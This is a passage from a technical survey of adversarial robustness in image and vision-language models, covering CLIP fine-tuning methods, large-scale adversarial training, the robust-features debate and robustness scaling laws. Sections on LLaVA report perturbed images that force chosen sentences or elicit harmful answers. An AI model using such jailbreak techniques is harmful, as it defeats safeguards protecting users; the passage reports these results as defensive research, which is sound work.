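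Schlarmann and colleagues point out two problems with this loss. It involves only the sentences for the training classes, so an image's similarity to any other text can change freely. It also depends only on the direction of the image vector, so training may change the vector's length, and chatbots such as LLaVA use the length as well. Their alternative, FARE, uses no text or labels. It minimises

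$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original image network. The new network must give every permitted alteration of an image nearly the same vector that the original network gave the unaltered image. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this also protects CLIP's match with text:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{orig}}(x),\psi(t))\big| \;\le\; \frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2}.$$

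For example, if the vector moves by 5% of its length, its cosine similarity with any text's vector changes by at most 0.1. A chatbot can therefore use the new image network without being retrained.

Both methods take little compute. Schlarmann and colleagues went through ImageNet twice, with ten attack steps per image. Counting each attack step and each update as one pass through the network, that is about 28 million passes. OpenAI went through 400 million images 32 times to train CLIP, or 12.8 billion passes, so fine-tuning added about 0.2% to the computation.

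Wang and colleagues tested versions of CLIP fine-tuned at 4/255 on ImageNet and their own model, ΔCLIP, which they trained on attacked web images from the start. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy at 4/255, except in the first column, which gives only clean accuracy because standard CLIP scored zero under attack.

| Test images | CLIP before fine-tuning | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
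|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5% | 74.9% / 42.5% | 70.8% / 35.4% | 74.8% / 60.0% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs selected for difficulty) | 70.8% | 19.8% / 3.0% | 23.7% / 2.6% | 46.1% / 21.6% |
| Objects in unusual positions | 68.9% | 39.6% / 13.1% | 43.9% / 9.7% | 63.3% / 42.9% |
| Car models | 77.9% | 37.8% / 8.5% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 91.7% / 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 78.4% / 29.7% | 76.3% / 27.2% | 95.1% / 68.0% |
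| Satellite images | 62.6% | 22.5% / 6.5% | 18.2% / 11.1% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

### Why accuracy falls on other images

TeCoA hardly reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet, but lowered it by 51 points on ImageNet-A. The robustness also transferred poorly to other datasets. Of the photographs it classified correctly without an attack, the fine-tuned model still classified about 57% correctly under attack on ImageNet, but only 22% on the car dataset and 15% on ImageNet-A.

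Wang and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to ImageNet because the fine-tuning images lack diversity. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about methods that rely on class labels and proposes using detailed captions to guide the attack.

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset does little harm to accuracy on other datasets unless the training images are attacked. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on TinyImageNet in the standard way, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 went from 85.1% to 84.9%. With TeCoA, which trains on attacked images, it fell to 64.6%. On CIFAR-100, standard fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 57.1% to 59.5%, while TeCoA reduced it to 36.0%. A plausible explanation is that training on attacked images makes the model stop relying on many faint patterns, and a narrow dataset does not reinforce the ones that other tasks need.

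The choice of loss also matters. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model on ImageNet at 2/255 with several methods. Average clean accuracy over 16 datasets, including ImageNet, fell from 65.6% to 49.2% with TeCoA, 57.1% with FARE and 59.6% with their method, TRAG. TRAG's robust accuracy was also higher, at 35.1% against 26.3% for TeCoA and 29.3% for FARE. TRAG penalises movement of an image's vector most in the directions in which the text network's output changes when its input varies slightly, because movement in those directions is most likely to affect the match with text. A better loss therefore avoided more than half of TeCoA's drop in clean accuracy without new images.

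### Fine-tuning on noisy web pairs

If ImageNet is too narrow, training on attacked images from a more varied set should help. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled one million image–caption pairs from LAION-400M, a public web collection. Their method, AdvFLYP, keeps CLIP's original task of matching images with captions. During training, an attack alters every image in a batch to disrupt the matching, and the image network learns to match the altered images with their correct captions.

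Training and testing both used perturbations of up to 1/255. Averaged over 14 datasets, accuracy under AutoAttack was 34.9% for AdvFLYP and 32.2% for TeCoA, although TeCoA trained on slightly more images. AdvFLYP rose to 37.7% with two added penalties, which keep the model close to the original CLIP and make its output similar for clean and attacked images. Its accuracy on clean images was then 55.8%, compared with 51.4% for TeCoA and 62.0% for the original CLIP.

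Xing, Wang and colleagues also tested what caused the gain. Training on ImageNet with the matching loss and class names as captions gave 31.2% robust accuracy, slightly less than TeCoA. Replacing the class names with AI-written captions beat the existing methods but did not match web pairs, so the loss alone does not explain the improvement. The amount of web data also mattered, since the version with penalties reached only 31.8% when trained on 100,000 pairs.

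The advantage over ImageNet looks less secure in tests by Cui and colleagues. They used seven methods to fine-tune one CLIP model, separately on ImageNet and on CC3M, a collection of about three million image-text pairs from the web. For six of the seven methods, average robust accuracy at 2/255 was lower after training on CC3M. With FARE, for example, it was 32.7% after ImageNet and 30.1% after CC3M. Three of the 16 test sets use ImageNet's categories, which favours training on ImageNet, so the comparison does not show that web images are worse.

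Even in the experiments of Xing, Wang and colleagues, the benefit on unfamiliar kinds of pictures was small. On four datasets that contain objects from ImageNet's categories in other styles or settings, AdvFLYP's robust accuracy was 0.3 to 1.5 points higher than that of an improved form of TeCoA. A short round of fine-tuning on a few million web pairs is evidently not enough to produce results like ΔCLIP's.

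### Attacks from the start of training

Before ΔCLIP, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, had applied adversarial training to more than a billion web images. Its method, AdvXL, saves computation by training first on small images with weak attacks, then finishing with a short stage on full-size images with stronger attacks. On ImageNet, using 112 × 112 pixel images in the first stage cut that stage's computation by three quarters and lowered final robust accuracy by only two points. One attack step in the first stage worked as well as three. The final stage was essential, raising robust accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5%.

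Web images have captions but no class labels, so AdvXL trains the image network to match each attacked image with its caption. The text network comes from an existing CLIP-style model and stays fixed. The largest AdvXL model, with a billion parameters, reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with a previous best of 59.6%. AdvXL's training also included ImageNet, so its 71.0% is not directly comparable with ΔCLIP's zero-shot 60.0%.

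In one AdvXL experiment, Wang, Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the dataset by adding ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of about 13 million images, while keeping the network and the number of training samples the same. Robust accuracy, measured here under a 20-step attack, rose from 54.7% to 56.1%, and clean accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.8%. With 400 million web pairs and nearly nine times as many training samples, the same kind of network reached 62.2% robust and 80.5% clean accuracy. More varied data helped adversarial training even when the amount of training stayed the same, but the gain was larger when both increased together.

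ΔCLIP is meant to replace CLIP as a general zero-shot model. Its training objective is CLIP's own matching loss with an attacker inside:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L_{\text{match}}\big(\{(x_i+\delta_i,\,t_i)\}\big)\Big].$$

The attacker alters the images $x_i$ in a batch so that they appear to match the wrong captions $t_i$. Wang and colleagues first trained the text network on unaltered data and kept it fixed. They used DataComp-1B, which has about 1.3 billion pairs, and mixed its web captions in equal parts with AI-written captions. They trained the image network in three stages.

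| Stage | Image size | Attack steps | Budget | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

ΔCLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet was 74.8%, close to the 75.5% of OpenAI's CLIP. Under attack at 4/255, its accuracy was 60.0%, so the attack succeeded on about a fifth of the images the model had classified correctly. The attack hardly worked on images of car models. But ΔCLIP classified only 37.8% of satellite images correctly without an attack and 5.0% with one, and that 5.0% is lower than either fine-tuned model's accuracy under attack. Wang and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 1,000 images per dataset, so sampling error could shift a figure such as 60.0% by about three points either way.

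### What the attacks added to the cost

Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. A rough count shows how much of this was due to the attacks. Suppose that the cost of a pass through the network is proportional to the number of pixels, and that each attack step costs as much as an update. Without attacks, the three stages would cost the same as 2.1 billion passes with images of 224 × 224 pixels. With attacks, the figure is

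$$5.12\cdot\tfrac14\cdot 3 \;+\; 0.512\cdot 4 \;+\; 0.128\cdot\tfrac94\cdot 5 \;\approx\; 7.3 \text{ billion}.$$

The attacks therefore multiplied the training compute by about 3.5. The total is still below the 12.8 billion passes for OpenAI's CLIP, although each pass through ΔCLIP's larger network takes more compute. Most of the saving comes from using small images in the first stage.

AdvXL's largest model used about 12 times the computation of the previous most robust ImageNet classifier. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout training would have multiplied that computation by about 20.

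### Other differences between CLIP and ΔCLIP

OpenAI's CLIP is an imperfect control for ΔCLIP. ΔCLIP has a larger image network, was trained on about three times as many image-caption pairs, and learned partly from AI-written captions. It was also trained with a second loss, taken from the CoCa model, that requires it to write captions as well as recognise them.

The training data clearly affect some of the scores. Wang and colleagues also tested OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained in the standard way on a different set of 400 million image-text pairs from the web. It scored 89.6% on unaltered car photographs, much closer to ΔCLIP's 91.7% than to the 77.9% of OpenAI's CLIP. On ImageNet-A, OpenCLIP scored 46.5% and ΔCLIP 46.1%, so the attacks may have little to do with ΔCLIP's large deficit on that test compared with OpenAI's CLIP.

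The ideal control would be a network of ΔCLIP's size trained on the same images and captions, with the same schedule but no adversarial attacks. *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023) has the closest match in training data, a model that had standard training on DataComp-1B and reached 83.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet, eight points above ΔCLIP. That model was also larger than ΔCLIP and processed 12.8 billion images, more than twice as many, so adversarial training probably lowered ΔCLIP's clean accuracy by less than eight points. This comparison doesn't measure robust accuracy.

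The evidence on how each difference affects robustness is indirect. Making DINOv2 fifty times larger added less than one percentage point of robust accuracy. Cui and colleagues provide some evidence on the captioning loss, because they attacked a CoCa model with standard training. The model ranked a correct caption first for 89.1% of photographs without an attack and 6.9% under attack at 2/255. A smaller CLIP model scored 82.6% and 0.3%, so training a model to write captions might help a little. Adversarial fine-tuning with TRAG helped far more, raising CoCa's score under attack to 67.4%.

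None of these differences is likely to explain much of the rise from 0% to 60.0%, but they could explain much of ΔCLIP's lead over TeCoA and FARE, whose networks were smaller and started from OpenAI's CLIP. ΔCLIP was also trained at 8/255 in its last stage, twice the test budget, while TeCoA and FARE were trained at 4/255. Wang and colleagues credit ΔCLIP's diverse training data, which is plausible, but they did not test this by training the same network with the same budget on a smaller or narrower dataset.

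### Larger perturbations

Robustness falls quickly when the attack exceeds the budget used in training. The AdvFLYP model with penalties was trained at 1/255 and kept 37.7% average accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget, 20.4% at 2/255, and 4.0% at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues saw a similar decline on ImageNet, where FARE trained at 2/255 scored 46.1% at that budget and 16.6% at 4/255. Training at 4/255 doubled accuracy against 4/255 attacks to 33.3%, but lowered clean accuracy from 74.2% to 70.4%.

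Chatbots inherit some of the robustness of their image network. Wang and colleagues built ΔLLaVA by giving LLaVA the image network from ΔCLIP. They then built Δ²LLaVA by also adding adversarial training to the stage where LLaVA learns to answer questions about pictures. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next word of a sample answer while an attacker alters the picture to make the prediction fail. The table shows the version of Δ²LLaVA trained at 8/255. The scores measure accuracy on VQAv2, a collection of questions about photographs.

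| Chatbot | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with standard CLIP | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA with TeCoA | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔLLaVA | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| Δ²LLaVA | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

The second round added little at 4/255 but 11 points at 8/255, and it lowered scores on unaltered pictures by five points. Wang and colleagues also tried the second round on a LLaVA with standard CLIP, but training failed completely. They take this as a sign that adversarial pretraining has to come first.

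Wang and colleagues attacked each chatbot with a budget of 16/255, which is larger than any used in ΔCLIP's training. They tried to make it produce one of six chosen sentences, using ten pictures per sentence. The attack succeeded 65.0% of the time against FARE, 26.7% against TeCoA and 3.3% against Δ²LLaVA. TeCoA's rate makes it look more robust than it is, because any output other than the exact sentence counts as a successful defence. Even at 4/255, where no robust chatbot produced a chosen sentence, TeCoA's captions fitted the pictures only about half as well as ΔLLaVA's. Wang and colleagues suspect that TeCoA partly ignores the picture.

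Fine-tuned image networks also help against pictures designed to make a chatbot answer harmful requests. With standard CLIP, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 28 of 40 requests when the picture was altered by up to 32/255. Schlarmann and colleagues reduced this to 14 with TeCoA and 16 with FARE, about the same as with an unaltered picture. At 64/255, LLaVA gave 23 harmful answers with either network. The image network cannot stop the harmful answers that LLaVA gives without any attack, and they warn that stronger attacks may succeed more often.

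### Attacks of another kind

Wang, Li and colleagues trained AdvXL only against a limit on the change to each pixel value, but they also tested it under two other limits. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, one limit caps the overall length of the perturbation at 2, and the other caps the sum of all the changes at 75. The second would let an attacker turn 75 colour values from zero to full strength and leave the rest unchanged. AdvXL kept 70.4% accuracy under the length limit and 46.7% under the sum limit, compared with 56.2% and 33.8% for the best earlier models trained against the per-pixel limit. Its robustness therefore carried over to sparser perturbations, though less completely to the sparsest ones.

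A different search method can also expose weaknesses within the training budget. Xing, Wang and colleagues tested TGA-ZSR, a fine-tuning method that guides the model towards the parts of an image relevant to the text. At 1/255, it kept about 38% accuracy against each of two ten-step attacks, but 0.07% against the full set of four attacks in AutoAttack. Cui and colleagues measured 37.7% at the same budget using two of the four. The two attacks they left out may explain the difference, or the two groups may have trained the model differently. AdvFLYP lost only one or two points when its testers switched to AutoAttack, and AdvXL's 71.0% was measured against the full set.

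## Is adversarial training extra data or a different objective?

Adversarial training creates images that the original dataset did not contain, but they show the same objects. A network that goes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 images 200 times, with new perturbations each time, sees up to ten million different pictures of the dogs, trucks and ships in the original 50,000. The perturbed pictures add the assumption that the correct answer stays the same everywhere within the perturbation budget. Researchers have also tried building this assumption into the training images instead of the loss, which helps separate the effect of the data from that of the objective.

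### What a perturbed image adds

An attack computes a perturbation from an image, its label, the current network and the perturbation budget. The network is a product of the training set and some random choices, so only the budget adds new information. People set the budget by judging how much the pixel values can change without changing what the picture shows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the resulting task as "a local worst-case problem", in which predictions must be stable around typical examples but not everywhere in the input space.

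What a network learns from a perturbed image depends on the label. Suppose an attack alters a photograph of a dog so that a network classifies it as a cat. Adversarial training keeps the label "dog", so the network learns to ignore the perturbation. If the label were "cat", the network would learn to rely on the perturbation. Training on adversarial images therefore makes a model robust only if the images keep their original labels.

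Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, work out the effect of the assumption for two Gaussian classes with unequal variances, like those in Kumano's formula. With unlimited data and a small enough budget, adversarial training replaces each variance $s$ with

$$s_r = \frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda}+\frac{s^2}{4}},$$

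where λ shrinks as the budget grows. If λ is 10, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19 and a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137. As with Kumano's τ, the classifier then relies much less on the faint direction than the data alone would justify. Ilyas and colleagues call this a prior, meaning an assumption that the learner brings to the data.

### Why web images and random noise are poor substitutes

With enough ordinary images, there would be no need to assume that the label stays the same around each training image, because real images would fill that space and provide the evidence. Prach and Lampert estimate that this would take at least $10^{31}$ images for CIFAR-10, far more than any web crawl contains.

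Training on many slightly noisy copies of each image does not help much either, because random changes mostly cancel out. For a linear classifier with $d$ weights of equal size, the probability that random changes of size ε achieve at least a fraction $t$ of the worst-case effect is at most $e^{-dt^2/2}$. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the probability of achieving even 2% of that effect is less than one in ten trillion. If each of CLIP's 400 million training images had one noisy copy, almost certainly none of the copies would reach 2%.

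Adversarial examples can still lie close to almost every image. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves this for data spread over a high-dimensional sphere. If a classifier divides a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions into two halves, all but about one in seven million points lie within 0.1 of the boundary. A typical point is about 0.018 away. But a random step of length 0.1 usually moves the point only about 0.002 towards or away from the boundary, because most of the step runs parallel to it.

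Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and Shafahi and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fragile mainly because of the data's distribution rather than its dimension. Ilyas and colleagues add that geometry cannot fully explain this fragility, because adversarial training produces reasonably robust classifiers on the same images.

Much stronger noise can make standard training robust. With Gaussian noise of variance τ added to every measurement and the labels unchanged, standard training on unlimited data arrives at the weights $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$, which are the robust weights in Kumano's formula. In the earlier example with two measurements, protection against a change of length 0.3 required a τ of about 0.30. The noise in each measurement then has a standard deviation of 0.55, which is larger than the whole attack. The example also shows that the same assumption can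 be built into either the loss or the data.

### Rebuilding images from robust features

Ilyas and colleagues tried to put the assumption into the training images. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive, and robustly useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

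is still positive when the attacker chooses the worst permitted δ. Standard training has no reason to prefer a robust feature to an equally useful non-robust one.

To remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10, they first trained a ResNet-50 adversarially. For each training image $x$, they changed the pixels of an unrelated training image over 1,000 steps until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to $x$. They gave the rebuilt image the label of $x$. Any faint patterns left over from the unrelated image had no connection with that label. They then gave a new network standard training on the rebuilt images and tested it on ordinary photographs.

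Their budgets limit the perturbation's overall length, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each pixel value by about 2.3/255.

| Training images and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, length 0.25 | Robust accuracy, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, standard training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
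| Rebuilt with the robust network, standard training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt with a standard network, standard training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The rebuilt dataset had no more images than the original, so the improvement came from their content. This suggests that standard training does not always produce a fragile network. But the dataset still depended on the adversarial objective, because Ilyas and colleagues needed an adversarially trained network to decide which features to keep.

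Robustness also carried over only partly to new images. At a length of 0.25, robust accuracy was 77.3% on the rebuilt training images, 62.5% on rebuilt images the network had not seen, and 48.3% on ordinary test images. The first drop is the usual gap between training and test images, and the second comes from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images.

### Learning from seemingly wrong labels

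In their other main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough for ordinary accuracy. They altered each training image until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then used that class as the label. The changes had an L2 norm of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals. The images looked unchanged to a person, so the labels seemed wrong.

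In one version they chose the wrong class at random. In the other they always used the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". They then trained new networks on these images in the standard way and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
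| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The shifted labels are the stricter test because a network that relied on the visible cat in a picture labelled "deer" would call cats deer at test time. On CIFAR-10, the network gave the shifted answer for only 16.2% of the test images and the correct answer for 43.7%. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the perturbations, a network trained on the resulting images gave the shifted answer 65.5% of the time and the correct one 5.8%.

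The faint patterns that an attack changes therefore predict the labels of new photographs, so they are not just accidents of a small training set. Collecting more photographs of the same kind would give standard training more evidence for using them. This is a serious problem for the ordinary-data claim but does not conflict with the lower-bound claim. Ilyas and colleagues expect robust learning to need more examples, because a model that ignores non-robust features gets less information from each image.

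### Objections and replies

In a comment on the paper, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations also contained weak traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier on ten features that he could show were robust. Trained on the CIFAR-10 set with random labels, it classified 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly, so robust features may explain a good part of the 63.3% in the original experiment. With shifted labels, it reached only 6.8%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that version. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this concern was one of their main reasons for creating the shifted labels.

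Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even without perturbations. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, then collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified and labelled them with its incorrect predictions. A new network trained only on these unaltered images reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace sees this as distillation, in which one network learns indirectly from another's predictions.

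Engstrom and colleagues accept that something like distillation happens but say it supports their account. A network that mistakes a horse on grass for a frog may have learned that green backgrounds often go with frogs, which is useful information to pass on. They argue that the perturbed images could likewise produce an accurate classifier only if the perturbations contained useful features.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that do not contain such features. His attack pushed one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten others on the correct one. With perturbations limited to a length of 2.5, it fooled its target 99.3% of the time. The same images fooled a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary attack. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment, training on his images gave 2.8%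 accuracy on normal test images, compared with 33.2% for images from the ordinary attack.

This result weakens the distillation objection, because Nakkiran's labels also matched the first network's answers but did not produce an accurate new classifier. It also shows that some adversarial examples are errors peculiar to one network. Engstrom and colleagues agree, and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features or that the dataset is the only cause.

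Nakkiran also gave an example of fragility without non-robust features. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Changes of 0.01 per pixel value then altered its predictions on almost every test image. Stopping after one round of training gave a robust network, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

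Real datasets contain wrong labels too. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade, 2020) reports some in MNIST and CIFAR, and reports that robustly trained networks fail to fit some of them. But removing the wrong labels did not make standard training robust.

### Later tests of the two experiments

The rebuilt images gave less robustness than the original tests suggested. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, trained four networks on the version that Ilyas and colleagues had released. With perturbations of length about 0.5, a small convolutional network kept 63.7% accuracy against a 20-step gradient attack but 0.5% against AutoAttack. At about 0.25, the four networks scored between 7% and 26% against AutoAttack. The networks were so confident that their gradients almost vanished, a problem Croce and Hein had found in another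 network. Gradient attacks therefore gained little from extra steps, even the 2,500 that Ilyas and colleagues had tried.

The collapse was only partial in some tests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, point out that Tsilivis and colleagues had left out the usual data augmentation, which randomly crops or flips training images. With augmentation, Li and colleagues measured 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of length 0.5, close to the 21.9% in the original paper. Rebuilding the images can therefore give some robustness, though far less than adversarial training, and how much depends heavily on the training recipe.

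Tsilivis and colleagues also tried to design a robust training set. They adjusted 40,000 CIFAR-10 images until a simplified mathematical model of a network, fitted to those images, resisted attacks on other photographs. A convolutional network given standard training on the adjusted images scored 67.0% against a gradient attack at 8/255 but 0.0% against AutoAttack. With adversarial training, the same type of network scored 31.5% and 26.2%. They leave open why changing the data works so much worse than changing the loss. One plausible reason is that a fixed dataset stays the same when a network learns a new fragile way to fit it, while adversarial training generates new attacks against the current network at every step.

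Li and colleagues then asked whether non-robust features are useful to other learning methods. They made datasets that kept only the robust or only the non-robust features of a supervised network, and trained four kinds of model on them. One learned from labels, and the others learned without labels by matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches, or removing noise. Li and colleagues divided each model's accuracy by the same method's accuracy with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On TinyImageNet, the lowest ratios were 0.67 and 0.13.

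They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one learning method. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between learning methods. Their explanation gives the training objective a larger role than Ilyas and colleagues did. If non-robust features were purely a property of the images, their usefulness should depend less on the learning method.

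But the low ratios may have another explanation. In the dataset of non-robust features, each picture mostly shows something unrelated to its label, and only faint patterns match the label. Nothing about training without labels would favour those patterns over the visible picture, even if they predict the label well. DINOv2 was trained without labels and is still extremely fragile, so avoiding supervised learning does not prevent the problem.

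### Separating sample size from the objective

Ilyas and colleagues describe a dataset on which only the objective is at fault. Standard losses lead to an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training leads to one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. A simple example with squared error shows how this can happen. Let each input consist of two measurements,

$$(x_1, x_2) = y\,(m,\; 0.1), \qquad y=\pm1,$$

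where $m$ varies between 0.5 and 1.5. The sign of either measurement gives the label. The score is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and standard training tries to make it equal $y$. Two examples with different values of $m$ are enough to force the solution $w_1=0$ and $w_2=10$, because only the faint measurement always has the same size. More examples lead to the same answer, and an attacker who can change each measurement by 0.2 defeats it every time.

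Adversarial training minimises the average square of

$$|1-w_1m-0.1w_2| + 0.2\,(|w_1|+|w_2|).$$

Relying on the faint measurement can lower the first term by at most $0.1|w_2|$, but it raises the second by $0.2|w_2|$. The best $w_2$ is therefore zero, and the classifier uses the large measurement, which the attacker cannot reverse. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) proves a related result for a two-layer convolutional network on artificial images, where adversarial training strengthens robust feature learning and suppresses non-robust feature learning.

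In the Gaussian dataset of Schmidt and colleagues, the only obstacle to robustness is a small sample. In high enough dimensions, no algorithm can learn a robust classifier from so few examples, so an adversarial loss cannot help. With many examples, averaging the unperturbed data is enough to learn one.

The two causes can also occur together. Suppose we add a measurement that always equals $0.1y$ to the Gaussian dataset. Standard training on many examples relies on this measurement, but an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can erase it. That leaves the original Gaussian problem, which still takes many examples to solve.

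| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Two measurements: fragile<br>Gaussian: fragile<br>Gaussian with faint clue: fragile | Two measurements: robust<br>Gaussian: fragile<br>Gaussian with faint clue: fragile |
| Many examples | Two measurements: fragile<br>Gaussian: robust<br>Gaussian with faint clue: fragile | Two measurements: robust<br>Gaussian: robust<br>Gaussian with faint clue: robust |

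Results on simple data do not always hold for photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) proves that training against an arbitrarily strong attacker can still give perfect clean accuracy on a Gaussian task, which does not happen on CIFAR-10.

Still, CIFAR-10 behaves most like the Gaussian dataset with the faint clue. The 500,000 extra images that Carmon and colleagues added did not improve robustness under standard training, but they helped when the loss penalised changes in the model's answer. Changing the loss without adding images was not enough either, since adversarial training on the original 50,000 images reached only 47% robust accuracy on new ones.

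## How much data does adversarial training need?

Researchers have raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47% to more than 70%, largely by adding tens or hundreds of millions of computer-generated images to adversarial training. Each further gain takes far more images or computation than the one before, and some errors may remain no matter how much data they add.

### A formula for robust loss

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used 238 training runs to measure these returns. They adversarially trained WideResNets, a common type of image network, with 6 to 316 million parameters. The training sets contained 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, and the budget was 8/255. The networks saw almost every image only once, so a larger dataset gave them more distinct images to learn from.

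The images came from diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Bartoldson and colleagues produced seven levels of image quality by changing the generator and the number of steps. They measured quality by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A perfect generator would have an FID of 0, and theirs ranged from 1.65 at best to 35.54 at worst.

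With their fitted values, the test loss is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $F$ their FID. The loss combines errors on unaltered images with changes of answer under attack.

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third depends on neither, so it is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images of the same quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the three terms from 40 runs with one generator, covering eight network sizes and five dataset sizes. If the loss of a network of fixed size levels off as images are added, it approaches the sum of the first and third terms. Comparing networks of different sizes then separates those two. Bartoldson and colleagues used three other generators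 to estimate the effect of FID. Their formula predicted the losses for two generators they had left out, though it fitted the lowest-quality images poorly.

A straight line converts loss into robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 125.8\% - 75.0\% \times L.$$

Their best network had 366 million parameters and processed 500 million images, drawn from the original photographs and 300 million distinct generated images. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. For this network size and 500 million images with an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which gives a predicted robust accuracy of 73.7%. The agreement is slightly lucky, because the line was fitted to a weaker attack that usually gives figures about one point higher than AutoAttack.

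The third term alone caps robust accuracy at about 70% for images with an FID of 14.26, 84% for an FID of 1.65, and 90% for perfect images.

The runs also showed that the previous record holder, a network with 267 million parameters and 70.7% robust accuracy, had been trained on too few images. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.6%.

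### The computation needed to approach the ceiling

The formula predicts that training the best network on ten times as many images would add about 2.3 points of robust accuracy, and that giving it ten times as many parameters would add about 1.9. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert gained about five points by doubling the data, although they measured certified accuracy under a different limit.

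Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations even with perfect images. That is about 700 million times the computation used for their best network, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. The most efficient use of that computation, according to their formula, would be to train a network with about 3 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion images.

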